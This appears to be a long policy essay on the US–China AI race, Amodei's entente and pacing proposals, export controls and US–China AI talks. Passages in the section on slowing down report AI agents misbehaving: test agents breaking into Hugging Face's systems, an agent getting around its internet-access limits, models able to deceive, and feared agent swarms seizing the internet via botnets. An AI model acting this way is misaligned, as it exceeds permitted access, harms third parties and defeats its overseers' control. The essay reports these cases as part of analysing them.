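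Another participant was unsure that this counted as an arms race, which usually means building up weapons quickly. A third would not go as far as the first but had always thought work on export controls was a mistake and likely to make a race worse.

The main defence concerned the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University whose staff did much of the early work on chip controls. A commenter remembered CSET as a calming influence that had corrected exaggerated claims about Chinese AI, because its researchers thought that false fears made a race more likely. Someone replied that the export controls were themselves hawkish, because their main motive was to beat China at AI. The commenter accepted that some supporters of the controls wanted to dominate China, but said they did not want to do so by investing heavily in AI. They apparently liked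 the controls partly because they set China back without pushing the United States towards AGI.

China retaliated in December 2024, one day after Washington widened its controls, by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. Chinese developers also adapted. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier restrictions, and uncertain access to American models may have made open models more attractive.

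This is fairly good evidence that the controls worsened a trade conflict and gave China, which had set up its first national chip fund in 2014, another reason to make its own chips. But a country can want its own chips without wanting AGI, and the argument on the EA Forum was too quick to infer the second from the first.

### Talk of two teams

People in AI safety worried about this kind of advocacy before Amodei wrote either essay. In August 2023 a safety researcher complained to the Center for AI Safety about its newsletter, which had said that China was trying to preserve its access to chips by smuggling them, buying ones just below the legal limit, and investing in its own industry. He asked who "China" was. He pointed out that smugglers, internet companies and ministries do not act together, and that Nvidia, an American company, had designed chips to fit just inside the rules. He also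 thought that Google and Microsoft cared much more about each other's chips than about Alibaba's.

The researcher feared that if people talk about two teams, they will start to think like two teams and miss outcomes good for both. One reader agreed with much of this but replied that governments do matter, and that the American government cares a great deal whether Google or Alibaba gets more chips. Another thought it was pointless to avoid calling the situation a competition when it is one.

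The complaint shows that people worried about AI commonly talked in terms of national competition more than a year before Amodei proposed the entente. One participant in the later argument remembered "beating China" as the mainstream position in effective altruism shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Another thought that people mostly picked up such views after moving to Washington, where people are penalized for seeming soft on China.

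If that is right, some of the influence ran from Washington to the AI safety community, the opposite of the direction critics describe. Amodei's proposal fits this explanation quite well, since he took its name from a RAND draft.

### The lobbying study

The most detailed attempt to trace the race argument is an unpublished paper of April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. A co-author summarised it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The summary draws on newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions, press reports and interviews with China specialists. It compares what companies said about China with the policies they wanted and the contracts they won:

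| Who | Claim about China | What they sought or received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding, and later faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg warned in 2018 that American limits on uses such as facial recognition would help Chinese competitors | Less regulation |
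| Palantir and Scale AI | America must lead in military AI | Bigger military AI budgets, and contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million |
| A commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google | China's progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | A California safety bill would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
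| Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first | Tighter export controls |

Transformer calls Amodei "a key player" in spreading the ideas behind the Biden administration's approach, but it gives no example of an official who changed a decision because of him, and it devotes much more space to other companies and investors. It also makes the entente sound harsher than it was. It says autocracies would have to become liberal democracies to receive AI's economic benefits, whereas Amodei asked countries to support the coalition's strategy for promoting democracy.

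The evidence about OpenAI is more specific, but it does not show that the argument persuaded officials. One official who looked into Altman's claim about a Chinese project concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch".

The study is stronger on who used the argument and what they hoped to gain than on what effect the argument had. Cause and effect are hard to separate because a company may win a contract by warning about China, or may warn about China because it knows the Pentagon is already worried. Pentagon requests for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but ChatGPT's release and the war in Ukraine also occurred in that period.

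Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funded CSET and RAND and has close links with Anthropic. These ties give Transformer some reason to criticize Anthropic less, though it names CSET, RAND and Anthropic as influences on Biden's policy.

By 2025 companies were using the race mainly as an argument for lighter regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds this framing in major AI companies' responses to a government consultation on its AI Action Plan. Google, for example, wrote of a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy. A congressional hearing that year included the argument that America should beat China by innovating faster, without burdening developers with European-style rules.

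Amodei wanted export controls and at least some safety laws, so these companies were using his premise to reach a conclusion he rejected. He could probably have foreseen this, because once people accept that losing to China would be a disaster, anyone who opposes a rule can object that it will slow America down.

### What came before the essays

The dates give Amodei his best defence:

- **2017:** China announces its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and people in American technology and defence begin to describe a race.
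- **2021:** Schmidt's commission publishes its warning.
- **October 2022:** the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, a month before ChatGPT comes out. It tightens the rules in 2023 and 2024.
- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
- **October 2024:** Amodei proposes the entente strategy.
- **November 2024:** the congressional commission recommends a Manhattan Project for AGI.
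- **January 2025:** Amodei publishes his essay on DeepSeek, after President Biden has left office.

Amodei's essays therefore cannot have caused the original controls. The government also had its own reasons for the 2022 rules, in which it cited China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. That might have concerned any administration, even one that had read nothing about AGI.

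Ideas from AI safety circles may also have shaped those rules in another way. According to a WIRED magazine report cited by Transformer, several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did the main work on the rules. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. This is better evidence of influence than anything critics have found about Amodei's essays, because people who were thinking about AI and China later held jobs where they could act on their ideas.

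Biden's officials were certainly worried about losing. Axios reported in January 2025, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that every background conversation with them "came back to China". But by then the administration had been restricting chips for more than two years, and the report does not show who had persuaded them.

The commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project came only a month after the entente essay, which leaves little time for Amodei to have influenced it. An EA Forum user searched the list of testimonies for organisations close to effective altruism and found only CSET, which had given two. On a quick look, neither seemed clearly for or against an arms race. Aschenbrenner is a more plausible influence because he wrote earlier and argued directly for a race to superintelligence. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark called Aschenbrenner's essay series "influential".

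This defence is incomplete, because Amodei had been making part of his case for longer than the list suggests. In testimony in July 2023, he told senators that the United States should secure its AI supply chain to keep its lead. His advocacy could also have made the race worse even if something else started it.

The Trump administration is a better test, since it took office after the entente essay. It kept the language of a race but rejected much of Amodei's reasoning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is not imminent, there is much less reason to prioritize keeping chips from China over other goals. David Sacks, who was then Trump's AI adviser, wanted the world to run on American technology and thought it better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to develop its own.

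The US government required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, less than three months after Amodei had argued that China should not get it. This is the closest match in time between his advice and American policy. But members of Congress from both parties wanted the same restriction, and the government reversed it within months. It then approved the more powerful H200 despite his loud objections. These decisions show little sign that Amodei had a strong influence on policy.

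Amodei may have had a less visible influence by keeping officials from considering some proposals, which would leave no trace in the record. A commenter on one of his later essays objected that he dismissed pausing and cooperation at the outset, then used his reputation for foresight to define what serious people should consider. People expect an executive who thinks AI is harmless to oppose a pause, but Amodei is more persuasive because he thinks AI might end in catastrophe and still says America must not stop.

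### How Chinese readers responded

Chinese AI engineers read the DeepSeek essay. Geopolitechs reported that it may have attracted more attention in China than in the United States, and collected reactions from WeChat groups used by leading engineers, product managers and investors. One commenter wrote that blowing out someone else's candle "won't make yours shine any brighter." Many commenters thought Amodei was not entirely wrong but had left out inconvenient facts.

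*Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, a commentary written soon after the essay, was angrier. It said that many Chinese practitioners had publicly lost their basic respect for Amodei and Anthropic overnight, and likened the essay's effect to that of a "declaration of war". It expressed shock that Amodei, who had recently written about curing disease and poverty, was now calling for a unipolar world and using that term so openly.

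The commentary also accused Amodei of contradicting himself by claiming both that DeepSeek had smuggled 50,000 chips and that export controls were working. This is partly a misreading, since he thought the total included chips DeepSeek had bought legally. But readers can respond to what they think an essay says, so even the misreading is evidence of how badly this one was received.

None of this shows that the essay made China race. The reactions came from engineers and commentators, who do not set state policy. Many also rejected Amodei's view of AI as a contest that one country wins. The engineer whose rebuttal Geopolitechs translated compared AI to energy and cloud computing, and expected it to spread to Europe, Japan and India whatever the United States did. The commentary attributed Amodei's hostility mainly to business interests, because DeepSeek had shown a cheaper way to build reasoning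 models just as Anthropic was preparing its own.

Amodei's influence is also difficult to separate from that of other Americans. One engineer complained that Altman, Zuckerberg, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Amodei were all calling for restrictions on China, and that AI had become a matter of picking sides. He could have made the same complaint about the other three if Amodei had said nothing.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites some evidence of what the Chinese state did at the time: a Bank of China plan to invest 1 trillion yuan and a Reuters report that China had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The bank announced its plan in January 2025, within days of Amodei's essay, which is too soon for the essay to have prompted a programme of that size. The travel advice suggests growing suspicion, but DeepSeek's sudden fame is enough to explain it.

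The best evidence that American rhetoric does harm in China concerns the Trump administration's AI Action Plan rather than Amodei's essay. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the administration published it. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told a meeting there that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes the process that critics fear. A blunt statement from the US government would presumably have a larger effect than an essay by a company executive.

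Critics also have to reconcile their claim that the advocacy fed a race with the view, held by many of them, that China is not racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If that is right, two years of American advocacy had not yet produced the Chinese race that Tegmark expected. The critics can still argue that the advocacy made a future race more likely, or that it did most of its harm in the United States, by weakening support for regulation.

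*Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, a LessWrong post defending the company, doubts that Anthropic could have influenced China's pursuit of AGI except by letting Chinese companies copy its models, which Anthropic tried to stop when it found out. This seems right about direct influence, but it leaves out the indirect route, in which Amodei affects American policy and China responds.

### The missile gap

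Governments have raced before because they misjudged a rival. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, some American estimates suggested that it could soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to conclude that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

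The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles over the next few years anyway. Soviet leaders faced a much stronger opponent, and put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to narrow the gap. After they had to withdraw those missiles, they began a huge build-up of their own. The mistaken belief that the two countries were already racing had helped to start this arms race.

The American air force and its suppliers gained from the missile gap scare, as AI companies might from fear of China. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also encouraged the scare by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Chinese executives who announce that they are pursuing AGI may similarly make China look more committed than it is. Altman's reported claim about a Chinese AGI project is the closest parallel to the missile gap, since nobody has produced evidence that the project existed.

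The comparison with the missile gap fits Amodei's essays less well. He did not claim that China was ahead, and he argued at length that DeepSeek's achievement was smaller than people thought. If he was mistaken, it was about China's intentions or future capabilities. That kind of mistake might last longer, because satellite photographs could show how many launchers the Soviet Union had but cannot show whether a government wants AGI.

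A race can also continue after its original reason has gone. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one, but Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason. Even if somebody proved that China had no interest in AGI, American companies would still compete with one another.

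The missile gap also shows how hard it is to assign blame. President Eisenhower had started the Minuteman programme before Kennedy took office. Even with many declassified documents, historians still disagree more than sixty years later about how many fewer missiles the United States would have built without the scare.

### Telling contribution from coincidence

The most direct evidence would be a record written while officials were making a decision. A draft that changed after somebody circulated Amodei's essay, or a memo that used it to reject talks with China, would show that officials read the essay and that it affected the decision. Most of Biden's presidential records will not be open to public requests until 2030. Former officials could say sooner what they had read and which alternatives they were considering, although people do not always remember accurately why they believed something.

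Researchers could also look for ideas that are distinctively Amodei's. Fear of China and support for chip controls were common before he wrote, so finding them in a policy is weak evidence that he influenced it. An offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support a coalition's efforts to promote democracy would be much stronger evidence. The United States has not adopted that part of his plan. The Trump administration wants to spread American technology widely, but mainly to win markets and set standards.

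An internal Chinese report citing the essays as a reason to put more money into AGI would support the critics, as would testimony from Chinese safety advocates that Amodei had made their work harder. A sharp rise in Chinese spending on very large training runs after an American announcement, but not after other news, would also support them. Spending on chips would not be enough, because export controls give China a reason to make chips whether or not it wants AGI.

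An experiment could test whether the argument persuades people. Researchers could give some congressional staff the entente essay, others an essay by Tegmark, and others something unrelated, then ask them all about export controls, safety laws and an agreement with China. This would measure changes in opinion, not policy, but it would replace one of the guesses in the opening calculation with a measured value.

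Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to pace itself provided a rough test of his influence. If his words had driven the government's belief in a race, a change in his message should have weakened it. Within days, President Trump insisted, in a remark quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This suggests that the belief no longer depended on Amodei, if it ever had. But it is easier to persuade a government to do what it already wants, so he may still have had some influence when he argued for a lead, even if his call for restraint had very little.

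## Whether slowing down was possible: the record of 2025 and 2026

Defenders of a democratic lead assumed that nobody could slow AI down, so it was better for a democracy to lead, and that the leader would then spend some of its lead on safety. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to pace itself. His call cast doubt on the first assumption, and in it he offered to act on the second.

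### Two camps

In 2025 Tegmark divided the AI safety community into two camps by the first assumption. One, he wrote, wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and would rather their own company or country built it. The other opposes racing because it expects the result to be uncontrollable or tyrannical, or to kill everyone. He added that the first camp tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while the second tends to prefer binding standards like those for medicines.

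Tegmark's evidence was a public statement from that year against building superintelligence before people know how to do so safely. He invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign it, including Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but none of them did. He did not think that working for an AI company showed which camp someone was in, because an employee of one told him that only fear for their career had stopped them from signing.

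One reader accepted the division, concluded that most of effective altruism's money and influence was in the first camp, and stopped identifying with the movement. Another replied with an informal poll of 39 people whose results did not fit the division. Only 2 wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American laboratory. Five wanted AGI never to exist, 10 wanted some kind of pause now, and 8 would pause after a particular event or once AI reached some threshold. Most of the rest wanted other regulation. The first reader objected that no large donor or major organisation had voted. That is a fair complaint, but people who would let development continue for now and stop it later fit neither camp.

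Tegmark's categories also combine a judgement about whether racing is wise with a prediction about whether anyone can stop. That prediction might be true of only some actors. A company can stop by itself if it is willing to lose money. To slow all the companies in a country, a government has to pass a law or let competitors cooperate. Two hostile governments also need a way to check on each other.

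### One company at a time

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It rewrote this policy in February 2026 and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company has argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the public deliberation it thinks is missing. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) quotes that passage from the newsletter The Deep View in his commentary *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

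The defenders argue that only the leading country can be careful without falling behind, and this applies the same argument to companies. It is good evidence for them, because Anthropic had more reason than most companies to keep such a promise. But it shows what Anthropic was willing to do rather than what was possible. The company could have kept the promise and accepted the loss of business. Also, because several American companies are close to the frontier, a promise that depends on a significant lead may never take effect.

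Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work that summer anyway. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in August that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed less severe incidents, halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools.

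These pauses disprove the strongest version of the defenders' claim, that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop. They are weaker evidence that a long slowdown is possible. A rival cannot gain much in two weeks, and a company whose agents are attacking strangers has ordinary legal and commercial reasons to stop. The pauses also came late. As Mowshowitz noted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and noticed only after the attack.

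### The July letter

Many of the people who build these systems wanted the option of a longer slowdown. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other frontier companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to stop. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

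The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, defined "pacing" in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when AI above a given level of ability appears, either in one country or internationally. It offered tentative rules for the United States alone.

The letter makes it hard to argue that everyone close to the technology considers a slowdown hopeless. But it also asks a government to help develop tools, which supports the defenders' narrower point that those tools do not yet exist.

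### What Amodei asked for

Amodei took up the phrase about six weeks later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

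He still thought that the earlier calls for a pause, which began in 2023, had made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so using them to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and researchers can learn from them. He believed that if a slowdown gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability, and companies used it for alignment research, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

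His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
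2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying them seriously.

Amodei did not propose to halt training, and he promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or America's lead in AI. His position on China follows from that promise. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarises it as the view that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei warned that those projects would take the alignment risks American companies were trying to avoid,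 and that if they succeeded, China could dominate democracies militarily. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wanted restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation. According to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down as well.

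In the essay, Amodei keeps the entente strategy's democratic coalition, chip restrictions and lead, but gives up scaling as quickly as possible. He had told Schneider in 2025 that a lead would give America time to make its systems safe, and he now proposes to use the lead that way. Defenders can fairly say that he is trying to follow through on what he said.

In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei hoped that a temporary lead might become durable because AI would help build better AI. By September 2026, this process was his first reason for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. If American companies obeyed such limits, their lead could not become durable in the way he had hoped, and a rival that ignored the limits might overtake them. His plan therefore depends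 even more on chip controls than before.

In the November essay, he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first and he believes it can be safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

### How much slowing a lead allows

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the democracies' lead over China is probably shorter than that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China about 6 to 7 months behind at the end of 2026. If democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, they cannot gain a year unless China slows down too.

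ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese progress would slow too, even without an agreement, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Chinese companies learn from American models' answers, copy methods that have already worked, and benefit from published research and stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

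A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the lead is 7 months and American companies slow to half speed. How much time they gain before China catches up depends on what happens to the speed of Chinese progress:

| Chinese speed during the slowdown | China catches up after | Time gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of normal | 14 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 28 months | 14 months |
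| 60% | 70 months | 35 months |
| 50% | never | no limit |

The first row is Amodei's rule that a country can slow down only by the length of its lead. For the leading country to gain a year before losing its lead, Chinese progress would have to fall to about 79% of its normal speed, and for it to gain two years, to about 65%. That does not seem absurd if copying accounts for as much of China's progress as ChinaTalk thinks. But Chinese companies might do more research of their own if they could no longer copy, so a speed measured while they still could may not last.

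ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits how much computing power companies use or how far they automate their research. This would eliminate a substantial part of the American lead, though probably not all of it. Each improvement in AI takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so losing some computing power shortens the lead by less than one might expect. By the formula used earlier for chips, halving America's advantage in computing power would shorten its lead by two to six months, depending on how fast Chinese training runs are growing.

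In the second kind of slowdown, companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. Chinese companies would then have to wait longer for new models to copy, and the true gap might even widen. This kind of slowdown best protects the lead, but it does little about loss of control, because the most capable models would still exist inside the laboratories. It would not have prevented the accident that persuaded Amodei to ask for a slowdown, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

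### Reactions to the essay

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also endorsed the idea but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. This is essentially ChinaTalk's second kind of slowdown.

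In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, objected to leaving the decision to the industry. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits whoever is ahead. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it also fits the defenders' prediction that a leader would be more willing than its rivals to slow down.

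Bauschard thought that Amodei contradicted himself by warning that AI may escape its makers while treating it as an obedient weapon in China's hands. Amodei has a partial answer, because his passage on China says that Chinese projects might either lose control of AI or keep control and win. Bauschard's other questions are harder to answer. He asks what a country leads in, since one might have the best model and another the factories that make drones. Like Katzke and Futerman, he fears that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China to strike first, perhaps against Taiwan. He still accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues.

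Mowshowitz answered the November essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers and other companies copy them. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can run this race to the top, which encourages its competitors to run both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also pointed out that Amodei had weakened his own case for staying in front by acknowledging that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

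Chinese commentators also saw more continuity than change. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cited experts who thought that Amodei and the politicians who disagreed with him both wanted to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said that AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running." State media had obvious reasons to publish this view, but Amodei did ask for tighter chip controls on China in the same essay in which he asked for its cooperation.

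By Tegmark's test of policy, Amodei had moved towards the second camp. In his November essay, he asks Congress for compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as the speed limits. He remained in the first camp on the question Tegmark cared about most, because he still intended to build the technology.

### Washington's answer

The US government mostly refused to slow the industry down. On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. President Trump told the United Nations that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). At the end of the month leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encouraged steps like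 Amodei's evaluators but was voluntary.

This is the best evidence for the defenders' first assumption. The heads of several leading laboratories had said they wanted to slow down, which should have made coordination within one country about as easy as it will ever be. Their government still declined to require it. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, compared the episode to Oppenheimer's disagreement with President Truman after the atomic bombings and concluded that the slowdown probably would not happen.

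However, Washington refused because of a political judgement that another president or Congress could reverse. In Business Standard, a scholar of technology and international relations cited polls in which about 8 in 10 Americans shared the concerns about AI and security. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The scholar also argued, as ChinaTalk did later, that slowing American AI would slow China's. If that is right, Johnson's objection is much weaker than it sounds, and the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for a treaty.

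### The dialogue with China

Trump was opening talks with China while refusing to restrain American companies. The two governments had held one earlier round, in Geneva in May 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers a failure. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The governments held no more direct talks on AI safety for two years, although Biden and Xi agreed later in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons.

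Trump and Xi revived the idea of AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that they had agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said America could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Amodei's defenders can cite this as a case where a lead made agreement easier. But America was also ahead in 2024, when the talks achieved little, so being ahead was not enough.

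In September, four days after Trump posted that whoever wins AI wins, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They differ only in the name, which the Chinese version gives as the AI Dialogue, and in the date of the next exchange, which the American version gives as "by November" and the Chinese version as in November.

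Bessent said in a speech that month that the dialogue had begun. Besides the channel for incidents, he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to hold their third meeting of the year.

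The two presidents discussed AI there, as they had promised, but it is less clear whether officials also held a working session. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. This goes further than the earlier understanding about nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

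The talks show that the two governments can discuss AI while competing over it, which some defenders doubted, but so far neither has given up any ability or agreed to build anything more slowly. A channel for incidents is useful after something goes wrong. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any international regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

### Proposals for verified restraint

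Some people worried about AI have designed agreements that would require much more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published one in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computation anyone could use to train a model. Members would check compliance by tracking advanced chips and verifying how they were used. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. The designers thought the agreement could work with existing technology, but acknowledged that better training methods could weaken it and that no government yet had the will to adopt it. The AI Futures Project published its own plan for an international effort, *AI 2040: Plan A*, shortly before the July letter.

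These plans too face the objections that commenters raised under *The Hopium Wars* about ever smaller machines and secret military sites. Scott Alexander's worry about Chinese chipmaking during a pause also applies. The ban on research looks even harder to enforce than the cap, because a government can't count ideas the way it can count chips.

It is also unclear what China would get in return. In 2024 its diplomats wanted the United States to lift export controls. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Washington should refuse any deal that trades chips for promises about safety, and considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable. Amodei likewise wants to cooperate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". That leaves China's own fear of losing control of AI, the motive Tegmark has relied on since 2024, as its main reason to accept limits.

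Amodei's evaluators might eventually help with verification. Anthropic has begun working with some, and if they can reliably tell whether a company is keeping to a speed limit, governments would have a tested method. But American companies are admitting evaluators they chose, under laws they can appeal to. An evaluator with an employee's access would also learn a company's most valuable secrets. For the method to work between the United States and China, Chinese companies would have to trust foreign evaluators with such secrets, and American companies would have to trust evaluators acceptable to Beijing.
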